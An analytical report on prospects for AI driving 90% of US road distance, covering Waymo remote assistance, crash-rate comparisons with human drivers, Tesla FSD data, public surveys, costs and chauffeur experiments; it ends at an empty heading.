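Typically, when the software can't confidently interpret something, such as a lane half blocked by a delivery van, the car sends a request for help. A person then views the camera feeds and answers a question or suggests a way round. Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies in 2026, describes such workers as giving approvals or clarifications while the car's own system remains responsible for driving. Waymo told the senator that its cars can reject the advice and that nobody steers them remotely. Some staff could move a stopped car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training,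 according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*.

These miles still count as driverless. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that the system is "highly automated" but has many people behind the scenes. A stop is much less serious than a critical disengagement, because the car has detected its own uncertainty, whereas a Tesla driver usually steps in because the car hasn't. Waymo's 200 miles therefore shouldn't be compared with FSD's 1,950. The cars that entered the Burlingame closure made the more dangerous kind of error, which a count of requests for help may miss.

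The need for remote assistance affects how widely driverless cars can spread. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and the fleet drove just over 4 million miles a week. At that staffing level, driving 90% of today's American distance would require about a million assistants on duty at all times. The real number would probably be lower. If the cars stopped as often in February as they later did in California, the assistants had more than half an hour for each stop, so they either had time to spare or spent much of it on other tasks. But cars would have to need much less help before households could run their own on the same system at a price most families would accept.

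### Moving to a new city

Companies usually prepare for a new city by having people drive there and training the software on the recordings. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a map could replace those recordings. They trained a model to imitate drivers in Boston, then tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where people drive on the left. The model reached its goal in only 42% of scenes.

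They then built a simulator from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density and filled it with copies of the model, which learned by driving among each other. A copy gained a point for reaching its goal and lost three quarters of a point for a collision or for leaving the road. A further penalty kept it from departing too far from the human habits it had learned in Boston. After this training the model succeeded in more than 90% of scenes, compared with 55% for a model that imitated 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore.

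Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. The share of scenes in which the car left it fell from 36% to 0.9%. Practising in the same way on Boston's streets helped much less in Singapore, so the local map mattered. This supports Waymo's use of maps, but it also suggests that preparing a new city could become far cheaper, which Waymo would need if it is to grow at the pace 90% requires. (Waymo helps to fund Wang's work.)

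The simulated cars had an easier task than real ones because the simulator supplied the positions of nearby vehicles, so the cars never had to recognise anything through rain or glare. Each scene lasted nine seconds, and about one in 80 still ended with the car off the road or in a collision. A twenty-minute ride is more than 130 times as long. Wang and colleagues say that their method does not make a car ready for real streets, where rare events and local customs could cause it to fail.

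### Why rare situations dominate

Once the software handles ordinary traffic, most of its remaining failures come from situations that are each rare. For example, a hypothetical car might fail in ten common ways, each once per 1,000 miles, and in 1,000 unusual ways, each once per million miles. Fixing the ten common problems would cut its failures from 11 per 1,000 miles to one. To reach one failure per 48,000 miles, engineers would also have to fix about 980 of the 1,000 unusual problems, and a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week would encounter each one only about four times a week.

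This is why quick early improvement is a poor guide to when the work will end. It is also the best reason to care about larger networks and simulation. A network that has learned what a flooded road looks like may avoid floods it has never seen, so one improvement can fix many unusual problems at once. FSD's improvement with version 14 is some evidence that this happens. The freeway incidents are evidence against it happening quickly, because Waymo had already tried to correct that exact problem, and roadworks are common, though their individual layouts are rare.

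The standard is harder to meet at scale. If self-driving cars covered 90% of the distance Americans drive today, with one critical failure per 49,000 miles, they would have about 61 million critical failures a year. Many would be harmless, but nobody in the car would be watching the road, ready to intervene in the others.

### Which roads carry the distance

AI could reach 90% of distance without driving everywhere, because traffic is concentrated on a small part of the road network. The Federal Highway Administration's road statistics give roughly these shares:

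| American roads | Share of road length | Share of distance driven |
|---|---|---|
| Interstates | 1% | 25% |
| National Highway System, including interstates | 5% | 55% |
| Local roads | 70% | 14% |

Self-driving software that never learned to handle farm tracks and mountain lanes would miss very little of the total distance driven. If AI drove every mile on larger roads, it would still reach 90% even if people did about 70% of the driving on local roads.

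By the same figures, automating freeways alone would fall well short of 90%. Even if AI drove every mile on the National Highway System, it would still have to drive 78% of the distance on all other roads to reach that share. Automating only cities wouldn't be enough either, because about 30% of American driving is rural. If driverless cars couldn't drive in snow and ice, and those conditions affected 3% of distance, people could drive only another 7% before AI's share fell below 90%.

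A private car could drive itself on only some types of road. Its owner might drive from the house to the interstate and then sleep, and the interstate miles would count as driverless. A robotaxi, however, must be able and allowed to drive the whole route, including the last street. If a robotaxi service reached 95% of addresses, and the two ends of each trip were independent, it would have to refuse almost 10% of trips. Those trips would probably be longer than average, because the missing addresses would mostly be in the countryside.

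## Crash records and the safety of AI driving

Waymo's driverless cars crash far less often than people do on similar city streets. The company calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone over 271.3 million miles to the end of June 2026. An institute funded by insurers used a different method and found a smaller reduction in crashes. No other company has published a record of comparable size, and none of these results cover freeways, rural roads or snow.

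### Comparing robotaxis with people

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. The human benchmark is the same rate for people driving on comparable roads, but the two can easily end up measuring different things, as an example from Waymo shows. In 2022 American police recorded 5.93 million crashes, or 1.9 per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.53 million vehicles, or 3.3 per million miles. A robotaxi company reports every crash that one of its vehicles is in, so 3.3 is the right benchmark. A robotaxi that crashed exactly as often as people do would look almost 80% worse than them if its rate were compared with 1.9.

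People also don't report many crashes to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of crashes that injure someone and most crashes that only damage property go unreported. Robotaxi companies, however, have to report much smaller incidents to NHTSA, which until June 2025 included a car scraping its underside while entering a car park. Researchers can raise the human rate to allow for missing reports, so that one recorded injury crash per million miles becomes 1.47. They can also count only crashes that few people would hide, such as those that set off an airbag, or read every robotaxi report and discard the trivial ones.

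Where the cars drive affects the comparison as much as how crashes are reported. Waymo takes its benchmark from police records in the counties where its cars run, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where the cars drive most, because dense areas have more crashes. It does not adjust for time of day, although crash rates rise late at night. Using a different group of human drivers would also change the benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares early driverless cars in San Francisco with human Uber drivers and supervised test cars. The groups had between 14 and 64 crashes per million miles, many times the national rate based on police reports.

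Chance also makes rates based on few crashes unreliable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless Waymos in Austin had two police-reportable crashes in 555,000 miles, or 3.6 per million miles, compared with 3.48 for human drivers. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well, runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million. Waymo's crash rate in Austin could therefore have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it.

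### Waymo's own results

Waymo's most detailed study is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), published in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The researchers sorted the crashes from 56.7 million driverless miles into eleven types and compared each with police records from the same areas. They found that crashes between vehicles at intersections had the largest reduction.

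Waymo has since applied the same method to nearly five times as many miles. These are the main types of crash in which somebody reported an injury, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| Rear-end | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

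Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark across all crash types. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and in most of them another driver probably hit the Waymo. In the two-vehicle rear-end crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, the Waymo was in front in 13 and behind in two.

The 95% figure for serious injuries comes from much smaller numbers. Waymo's cars had three such crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco, while human drivers would have had about 58. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%. Waymo leaves out cases for which it could not get a police report, and three more serious crashes among those would lower the estimate to 90%. The latest results are encouraging, though. Waymo (2026) reported a 94% reduction, or 47 fewer serious crashes, over 220 million miles to the end of March. That also works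 out at three crashes, so Waymo's cars had no more in the next 50 million miles.

### Insurance claims

Police reports contain little information about fault, so the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims, which other people make when they hold a driver responsible, for Waymo's cars and human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drew nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Those rates are 88% and 92% lower than the rates for human drivers in the same areas.

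Swiss Re and Waymo also compared the cars with recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment. Waymo (2024) announced that the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Because there were only two injury claims, the reduction in injury claims relative to all drivers could plausibly range from about 70% to 99%.

Insurers want more data before they change their prices. Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that NAMIC, an association of American insurers, is still asking for credible data on the frequency, size and causes of losses from automated cars, and on repair costs.

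### Checks by outsiders

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by American insurers and paid for their study. They started with 977 incidents that robotaxi companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed about a quarter, mostly because the incident was not on a public road, a person was driving, or there was no real crash. They then read the remaining 736 reports and judged that in 78% of them a reasonable person would not have called the police.

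Driverless Waymos were in 64 of the crashes that passed this test, over about 50 million miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The judgements are subjective, but the researchers counted every "maybe" against the robotaxis.

In San Francisco the reduction was only 35%, and the two studies' injury comparisons for the city depend heavily on the benchmark. Waymo puts its injury crash rate there 90% below a human rate of 6.71 per million miles. Teoh and colleagues' human rate is 1.27, for a wider area that includes Oakland. Allowing for unreported crashes raises it to about 1.9, and Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be only 64% below that. Waymo's benchmark better matches the streets its cars use, so 90% is probably closer to the truth, but the large effect of weighting neighbourhoods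 is a reason to treat the exact percentage with caution.

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for this kind of study. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which doesn't need mileage, uses public data to compare the mix of crash types across all driverless operators with the mix in a national sample of human crashes. Among driverless cars, the share of crashes in which one car turns across the path of an oncoming one was 23% to 46% of the human share, and the share of single-vehicle crashes was 19% to 56% of the human share. In the more severe rear-end crashes, robotaxis hit the car in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

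The mix of crash types can't show whether robotaxis crash less than human drivers, since a fleet could have the same mix and crash twice as often. Jang also used a language model to classify the companies' written accounts, and its classifications tended to follow the companies' version of events. In 26 crashes where the point of contact showed that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle, the model's classification matched in only seven. He therefore based the rear-end result on the coded contact points.

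Jang's most useful calculation is that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap in how often robotaxi and human crashes injure someone. About half of the driverless cars that crashed had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. As a rough correction, if all of Waymo's cars had carried people and injuries had risen in line with Jang's figures, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes are also down by 82%. This is a good answer on crash severity, but it doesn't change the injury figure.

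### The dispute over Tesla's robotaxis

A June 2026 report put Tesla's Austin robotaxis at one crash per 57,000 miles, while Tesla's safety report records no injuries from January to October. Both can be true because the first counts crashes and the second counts injuries.

The June figure covers all crashes that Tesla had to report, whatever their severity, and it mixes driverless rides with rides that had an employee aboard. Tesla's report covers only 2026, by which time driverless rides had begun, and its headline result leaves out crashes in which nobody was hurt. About one in ten of the 736 robotaxi crashes that Teoh and colleagues reviewed had a known injury, so a small fleet could easily have a dozen crashes and no injuries.

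Tesla's rate of one crash per 57,000 miles equals 17.5 per million miles, five times the human rate in Austin. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because the human rate includes only crashes reported to the police. If 22% of Tesla's crashes were serious enough for a police report, as in the IIHS sample, its rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, close to the human one. The real share is probably higher because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of the most trivial contacts just before Tesla's service began.

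Comparing Tesla with Waymo is fairer, and Tesla does badly. Driverless Waymos had 372 reported crashes in the IIHS sample, or one per 134,000 miles, under the older and broader reporting rule. Even if a quarter of Tesla's crashes were excluded for the reasons Teoh and colleagues used, Tesla's rate would be about 1.8 times Waymo's, with employees aboard for much of the time. But Tesla's count is small, and 18 crashes in a million miles is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one crash per 35,000 miles to one per 94,000.

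The absence of injuries is better evidence of Tesla's safety than its critics usually allow. Tesla had driven about 2 million driverless miles by the end of September and perhaps as many as 6 million by the end of October. Over that distance, human drivers would have had between 6 and 20 injury crashes on Waymo's benchmark for Austin, and Waymo's cars would have had between 1 and 3 at their Austin rate. If Tesla counts injuries as NHTSA does, including minor ones to people outside the car, its robotaxis are probably safer than the average driver on the streets Tesla has chosen. But the distance is too short to show that they are as safe as Waymo's.

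### Supervised FSD

When Musk claimed in spring 2026 that FSD was already ten times safer than people, he was referring to cars with a driver watching. Their crash rate measures the software and the driver together, so it can't show how safe the software would be alone. In Roth's data, version 14 had one critical disengagement every 1,950 miles. If even a tenth of these had ended in a crash without the driver, the software would crash about every 20,000 miles, far more often than people do.

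Owners may also drive difficult stretches themselves, and their cars are newer than average. The reductions in the Swiss Re study imply that recent human-driven cars have about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. A comparison between Teslas and all American cars would therefore favor Teslas even if the software had no effect on safety.

Supervision could also become less effective as the software improves. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the monotony of watching a car drive itself wears down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust the system too much. Supervised FSD could still be safer than ordinary driving. A convincing test would compare similar drivers in similar cars on the same roads, with and without FSD.

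### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

About one person dies on American roads for every 80 million miles driven. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At one death per 80 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would average 3.4 deaths over 271.3 million miles, with a 3% chance of having none.

More deaths mean that a fleet needs more miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is below the human one:

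| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 240 million |
| 1 | 380 million |
| 2 | 500 million |
| 3 | 620 million |

Waymo has passed only the first of these distances. It doesn't publish fatal crashes separately, but any would be among its three crashes with serious injury or worse. It has therefore had at most three fatal crashes, apart from any for which it lacks the police report. If even one person died, its mileage is too low by this measure.

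The national rate isn't an ideal benchmark, since it includes rural roads and freeways. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes on ordinary streets over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million. At that rate, they would have been in about six over the distance Waymo has driven. Zero or one for Waymo would be significantly fewer, but two or three could be due to chance. Waymo says that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths.

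Proving a tenfold reduction would take far longer. Even with no deaths, a fleet would have to drive 2.4 billion miles, which would take all American driverless cars combined about six more years at their current pace. A fleet that was ten times safer would average three deaths over that distance, so it would probably need several billion miles more.

### The "order of magnitude" claim

Waymo's cars already meet Musk's standard of being ten times safer than people on some measures, but not on most:

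| Measure | Who did the study | Times fewer than human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes with serious injury or worse | Waymo | 19 (range 7 to 94) |
| Injury liability claims | Swiss Re and Waymo | 12 |
| Property liability claims | Swiss Re and Waymo | 8 |
| Crashes with any injury | Waymo | 5.6 |
| Crashes that set off an airbag | Waymo | 5.5 |
| Injury crashes worth reporting to police | IIHS | 5 |
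| All crashes worth reporting to police | IIHS | 3 |

The gap is widest for the worst crashes, which matter most. The measures differ partly because of fault. A robotaxi can avoid nearly all the crashes it would cause and still be hit by other drivers, so its total crashes can't fall by a factor of ten while most other drivers are human. If AI drove 90% of the distance, a robotaxi would meet far fewer careless drivers, and its total could fall further.

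All these rates are per vehicle mile, but a robotaxi can also crash on its empty miles. If 47.9% of Waymo's miles were empty, as in California last summer, it would still have about a third as many injury crashes per mile with a passenger as human drivers, and about a tenth as many serious crashes. Waymo says that travel would have to grow by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but that figure is too low. At Waymo's present rate of injury crashes, its cars would have to drive more than five times as far as the human drivers they replaced to have as many.

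### Incidents that stopped or changed services

Single incidents have affected driverless services more than crash rates have. Teoh and colleagues describe two crashes that each ended a programme. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In 2023 another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, and the Cruise car dragged the person. Cruise had to sign an agreement with NHTSA for failing to report the crash fully, and its cars never returned to driverless service.

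Waymo's incidents have been less severe. One of its cars struck a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious accidents, opened an inquiry in 2026. Investigators will want to know whether a careful driver would have slowed down more beside a school. Waymo had seven pedestrian injury crashes where human drivers would have had 93, but that comparison doesn't settle the question because the human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers.

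Other problems hardly appear in crash statistics. Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in 2026, roughly its whole fleet, because they could drive onto flooded roads. Driverless cars have also blocked emergency vehicles, and a patient can die because an ambulance was delayed, even if there was no crash. The construction-zone incidents behind November's freeway pause wouldn't count as crashes either, yet the pause also covered cities where nothing had gone wrong.

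The cars share software, so one fault can affect every car at once, and one correction can fix them all. At Waymo's present size, a pause in service inconveniences its customers. If AI drove 90% of the distance and one company supplied half of that, a month-long pause by that company would stop 45% of all driving. If people drove those miles themselves instead, AI's share for the year would fall by almost four percentage points.

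### From present routes to 90% of distance

Nearly half of Waymo's reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, which freeways don't have. Its advantage could therefore be smaller on freeways, which carry a large part of American traffic. Rural roads may suit Waymo better, because drivers there often crash without hitting another vehicle, and Waymo has almost eliminated single-vehicle injury crashes in cities. But nobody has published a driverless crash rate for either kind of road.

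Insurers face a similar problem when a robotaxi company enters a new city. The usual solution, credibility weighting, combines a city's own crash rate with the average for all cities. With a weight of 0.4, a city's own record counts for 40% of the estimate and the average for 60%. In his paper on pricing, Jang studied 648 Waymo crashes over 116 million miles in four urban areas and found weights of only 0.12 to 0.46. Even Waymo's established cities had so little data that their own records counted for less than half of the estimate. For a city with no record, his model first gave predictions that ranged over several orders of magnitude. To narrow them, he had to assume that cities differ less from one another. He estimates that companies would need to operate in about twelve cities before his measure of how similar cities are clearly improved the predictions.

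But evidence about injuries can build up quickly. In Atlanta, Waymo needed only 5.4 million miles to show a significant reduction in injury crashes. About 90 robotaxis could drive that far in a year if each covered as many miles as Waymo's cars do in California. If the software performs as well elsewhere, companies could test it in dozens of cities at once, and the need for proof wouldn't by itself rule out AI driving 90% of distance by 2036. Evidence about deaths will take longer, as will evidence about driving in snow, which companies can collect only in winter.

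If driverless cars drove 90% of the distance Americans drive today and had serious crashes at Waymo's current rate, they would have about 33,000 a year, or 90 a day. Human drivers would have many times more over the same distance. But one crash was enough to take Cruise off the road, so AI could reach 90% only if governments and passengers came to judge driverless cars by their crash rates, as they already do with human drivers.

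## Surveys, prices and travel experiments

Most Americans say they would be uncomfortable in a driverless car, and only about a fifth say they would own one. Yet when researchers gave Californian households a chauffeur to simulate a self-driving car, the households drove their other cars half as much and travelled much farther in total. The chauffeur was free, but a driverless car currently costs most households much more than driving themselves.

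### What Americans say they want

Gallup asked the question closest to Musk's forecast. In October 2025, it asked adults what they would do if driverless cars became easy to get within 20 years. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* reports that 19% said they would own or lease one and 73% preferred a car they drive themselves. The figures were almost the same in 2018, at 19% and 75%.

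Expectations have changed more than preferences. About 65% of adults now think driverless cars will be common within ten years, so at least 38% both expect this and want to keep driving. If the 19% travelled an average distance and let AI drive all of it, while everyone else drove as before, AI would drive only 19% of the distance in private cars.

In a February 2026 Pew survey of 5,119 adults, 71% expected to feel "not too" or "not at all" comfortable in a driverless car, 16% somewhat comfortable, and 7% extremely or very comfortable (Bishop, 2026, *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car*).

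The motoring organisation AAA has tracked fear of self-driving vehicles for longer. The share of drivers who were afraid to ride in one rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. It then fell to 66% in 2024 and 61% in January 2025, according to FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). From 2024 to 2025, the share who would trust a self-driving vehicle rose from 9% to 13%. Kelley Blue Book gives the sample as 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 percentage points, so some of that rise could be chance. The 2025 survey came before Tesla's robotaxi service and much of Waymo's expansion.

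People seem more willing to try a self-driving taxi than comfortable riding in one. In a July 2025 Marist Poll survey of 1,542 adults, 58% of men and 31% of women, or about 44% overall, said they would take one. That is nearly twice the 23% in Pew's survey who would be at least somewhat comfortable doing so. Willingness also varies by where people live, with 31% of people in big cities very likely to try one, compared with 9% in rural areas.

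Public confidence in the safety of driverless cars has fallen, although by 2025 Waymo's cars had crashed much less often than human drivers on similar streets. In Gallup's poll that year, 58% thought roads would be safest with all or mostly human-driven cars, up from 47% in 2018. The share who thought all or mostly driverless cars would be safest fell from 28% to 19%.

### People who have ridden in one

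In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would feel extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had never ridden in one. Batur and Pendyala's *America meets the self-driving car* found a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. About 72% of past riders would feel at least somewhat comfortable riding alone, compared with 21% of other respondents.

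These surveys can't show whether a ride changes people's minds, because nobody asked the same people before and after their first ride, and those who choose to ride are probably less nervous to begin with. By Batur and Pendyala's figures, nearly 25% of adults are comfortable, and about 5% are both comfortable and past riders. Every comfortable rider could therefore have been comfortable before riding. Riders are also unusually young. Among adults aged 25 to 44, 12.8% have taken a ride, compared with 1.1% of those aged 65 and over.

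Some of the people who say they have ridden in a driverless car probably haven't. Pew found that 5% of respondents said they had, Batur and Pendyala 7% and Gallup 10%. Gallup's figure would amount to about 27 million adults. Waymo had driven 127 million driverless miles by the end of September 2025. If a little over half of those miles carried a passenger and the average ride was four miles, that is about 17 million rides, many of them taken by regular customers. Some respondents may have counted a trip in a supervised Tesla.

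Three in four adults want to be able to take control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong, and people who have ridden in one want this about as much as everyone else. A private car with a steering wheel could give them that control, but the standard Cybercab has no steering wheel.

### How much driving FSD owners hand over

Tesla owners who pay for FSD already decide on every trip whether to let software drive. The highest estimate of how often they do comes from the president of the insurer Lemonade, who said that half of its customers with FSD let it drive 90% to 100% of the time, according to Tesla North's *50% of Tesla FSD Users on Lemonade Insurance are Now Fully Autonomous* (2026). Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reported that Lemonade cuts its per-mile rate by about 50% while FSD is on. Its customers are therefore far from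 typical, because the discount attracts heavy users and encourages them to use the software more.

Tesla's own figures put the share much lower. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of safety data for European regulators, lists 27.1 billion miles driven by Teslas in North America in 2025. FSD on Hardware 4 drove 1.9 billion of them, or 7%. The tables leave out FSD on older computers, but Teslarati puts all FSD driving that year at 4.25 billion miles worldwide. Even if all those miles had been in North America, FSD's share would have been about 16%.

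Most Tesla owners haven't paid for FSD, which explains much of the gap. *Tesla Customers Drive Over 8B Miles With FSD* (Ashraf, 2026) reports nearly 1.1 million paying customers at the end of 2025. If there were about a million on average over the year, each covered about 4,250 miles with FSD, or 35% of a typical 12,000 miles. By spring 2026, the average had risen to an annual rate of about 5,800 miles per customer, nearly half of the typical distance.

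AI's share is higher in a small sample of enthusiasts. In June 2026, Teslascope, which collects data from volunteers' cars, recorded FSD in use on 65.9% of drives with one software version. The software did about 90% of the driving on those drives. If every car in America had this software and its driver used it as much as these volunteers did, AI's share by the broad count would be about 59%, the product of the two figures.

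Owners also use FSD more on motorways than on local streets. In Tesla's 2025 data, motorways accounted for 63% of FSD miles but 46% of manually driven miles, while local streets accounted for 4% of FSD miles and 11% of manual ones. This suggests that people let FSD drive long, dull stretches first and often drive the last few streets themselves.

Owners would probably use an unsupervised version more than they use the supervised one. They now have to watch the road whether the software is on or off, so they gain little by switching it on for a short errand. They would gain much more if they could read or sleep.

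### What it would cost one household

In 2024, Musk said that a Cybercab would cost about 20 cents a mile, or 30 to 40 cents with taxes, compared with about a dollar a mile for a bus, according to InsideEVs. Fares today are much higher. Rides with Amazon's Zoox could cost more than an Uber with a human driver, according to Carscoops' *Zoox Robotaxi Skips The Human Driver* (2026). Miller considers Waymo's $30 monthly membership poor value in *Waymo's monthly membership seems like a bad deal* (2026).

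Households invited by Tesla can now also order a driverless car. The Cybercab costs $29,990 plus $299 a month for a subscription, and owners can't run the car without it, according to Potter's *Tesla Cybercab Orders Open At $29,990. Subscription Is Mandatory*. Potter calculates a total of about $65,600 over ten years. Deliveries are due to begin in Austin in December 2026. The car has two seats and drives only within Tesla's robotaxi service areas. Musk has called the monthly cost "too high", according to TechRadar's *You can now buy your own Tesla Cybercab*.

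Suppose a household in Austin is choosing between these options:

- An old car loses $1,000 of its value a year, costs $1,200 a year for insurance and fees, and needs 25 cents a mile for fuel and repairs.
- A new car costs $30,000 and lasts ten years. Insurance and fees are $2,000 a year, and energy and repairs cost 15 cents a mile.
- A Cybercab has the same insurance and running costs as the new car, plus Tesla's subscription.
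- A robotaxi charges $3 a mile, roughly the price of an ordinary taxi, or one of two lower fares that companies might offer later.

All these amounts except Tesla's prices are assumptions, and they leave out loan interest and any resale value after ten years.

| Miles a year | Old car | New car | Cybercab | Robotaxi at $3 a mile | Robotaxi at $1 | Robotaxi at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
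| 2,000 | $2,700 | $5,300 | $8,860 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $800 |
| 5,000 | $3,450 | $5,750 | $9,310 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| 12,000 | $5,200 | $6,800 | $10,360 | $36,000 | $12,000 | $4,800 |
| 20,000 | $7,200 | $8,000 | $11,560 | $60,000 | $20,000 | $8,000 |

At $3 a mile, a robotaxi is cheaper than the old car only for a household that travels less than about 800 miles a year, and cheaper than the new car below about 1,750. At $1 a mile, the limits rise to about 2,900 and 5,900 miles. Robotaxis at those fares would mainly suit people who travel little by car, and these people account for little of the total distance. For a household that drives 12,000 miles a year to switch on cost alone, the fare would have to fall below 57 cents a mile if it would otherwise buy a new car, and below 43 cents if it has an old one. Musk's figure of 30 to 40 cents is below both thresholds.

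An operator could perhaps get close to that price. A company that paid Tesla's retail prices and drove each Cybercab 60,000 miles a year for five years would spend 16 cents a mile on the car and subscription. If nearly half of those miles were without a passenger, as Waymo's were in California last summer, it would spend 31 cents for each mile with a passenger, not counting electricity, insurance, cleaning and staff. Tesla's own cost would be lower because it wouldn't include a profit on the car.

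In this example, the privately owned Cybercab costs about $3,560 a year more than the new car at any distance, so it is never the cheapest option. Its owner is in effect paying not to drive. At an average of 30 mph, 12,000 miles take 400 hours, so the extra cost is about $9 an hour. Many people would pay that to work or sleep on the way. At 5,000 miles a year, the extra cost is $21 an hour. Most families would also need another car for trips outside the service area or with more than two people, and even an old one would add at least $2,200 a year.

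McKinsey expects the robotaxi market to be worth up to $430 billion in 2035, according to *Robotaxis* (Kunde, 2026). At $1 a mile, that would pay for 430 billion miles, less than 4% of the distance the world's vehicles drive now. Even at 40 cents a mile, it would pay for only 9%, so privately owned cars would have to do most of the AI driving that Musk predicts.

### The chauffeur experiments

In surveys, people have to imagine life with a self-driving car. Mustapha Harb, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues tried to simulate the experience with chauffeurs. A chauffeur can pick up a child, take the car home without passengers, or drive while the owner reads, much as a self-driving car could.

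A pilot study published in 2018 gave 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area up to 60 hours of chauffeur service in one week, and compared their travel that week with the weeks before and after. According to the summary in *How might travelers behave with privately-owned AVs?* (Brenneis, 2019), total distance rose by 83%, trips of more than 20 miles by 91% and evening trips by 88%. About a third of the added distance came from trips without the main participant, and the chauffeur was alone for most of that distance.

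*Simulating Life with Personally-Owned Autonomous Vehicles through a Naturalistic Experiment* (Harb, Malik and colleagues, 2022) reports the larger experiment, which ran in the Sacramento region from August 2019 to March 2020. The researchers invited 862 households that owned a car and recruited 50, of which 43 finished before the pandemic stopped the study. Each household had a chauffeur for 60 hours a week, 34 of them for one week and nine for two. The chauffeur drove the household's own car, and the household still paid for fuel, parking and tolls. The researchers tracked every household car by GPS and recorded people's trips with a phone app.

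| Change in the chauffeur weeks | All trips | Without the chauffeur's solo trips |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | +60% | +33% |
| Number of trips, by all means of travel | +25% | +3% |
| Trips of more than 20 miles | +75% | +50% |

People made hardly any more trips themselves but travelled further on each one. Most of the remaining increase came from the chauffeur driving alone, which made up 47.5% of the added distance. For most of those miles, the chauffeur was fetching someone or taking the car home, often to avoid paying for parking. One household sent its chauffeur on a 120-mile round trip to deliver a package.

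The chauffeured car's mileage rose by 114%, the mileage of the household's other cars fell by 53%, and mileage across all household cars rose by 66%. These figures imply that the chauffeured car's share of household mileage rose from about 71% to about 92%. The 92% is close to Musk's 90%, but it is an upper limit on the chauffeur's share, because two fifths of the households had only one car and anyone could drive the chauffeured car outside the 60 hours.

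The experiment's results differ most clearly from the surveys' for older people. In the Marist survey, 51% of Americans aged 60 and over said they were not likely at all to try a self-driving taxi, compared with 13% of those under 30. But in Sacramento, older participants increased their distance by 121%, the most of any group. One said she often passed up activities because she didn't feel comfortable driving in heavy traffic, at night or in unfamiliar places. Both results can be right, because the experiment used human chauffeurs and so measured how much people value being driven without testing whether they would trust software to drive them.

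The participants were also unusually keen on self-driving cars, and about two thirds agreed that they couldn't wait for them. Among the participants, 88% had a university degree, compared with 29% in the region. A third said they had moved some activities into the chauffeur week, although the researchers found no significant difference in total travel between the weeks before and after it. The 60% rise in distance falls to 44% if trips that started or ended outside the region are excluded.

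Other features of the design may have kept the increase down. Participants had to book the chauffeur's hours in advance, and 70% said they would have used the car more if it had really driven itself. Some felt awkward with a stranger in the car or didn't want to trouble the driver late at night.

Households that already drove more than 243 miles a week, or about 12,600 a year, may be the most useful guide to national traffic, because they account for much of the driving. Their distance rose by 27%, but by only 5% when the chauffeur's solo trips are excluded. Most of these households had little time left for more driving.

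### Extra travel and AI's share

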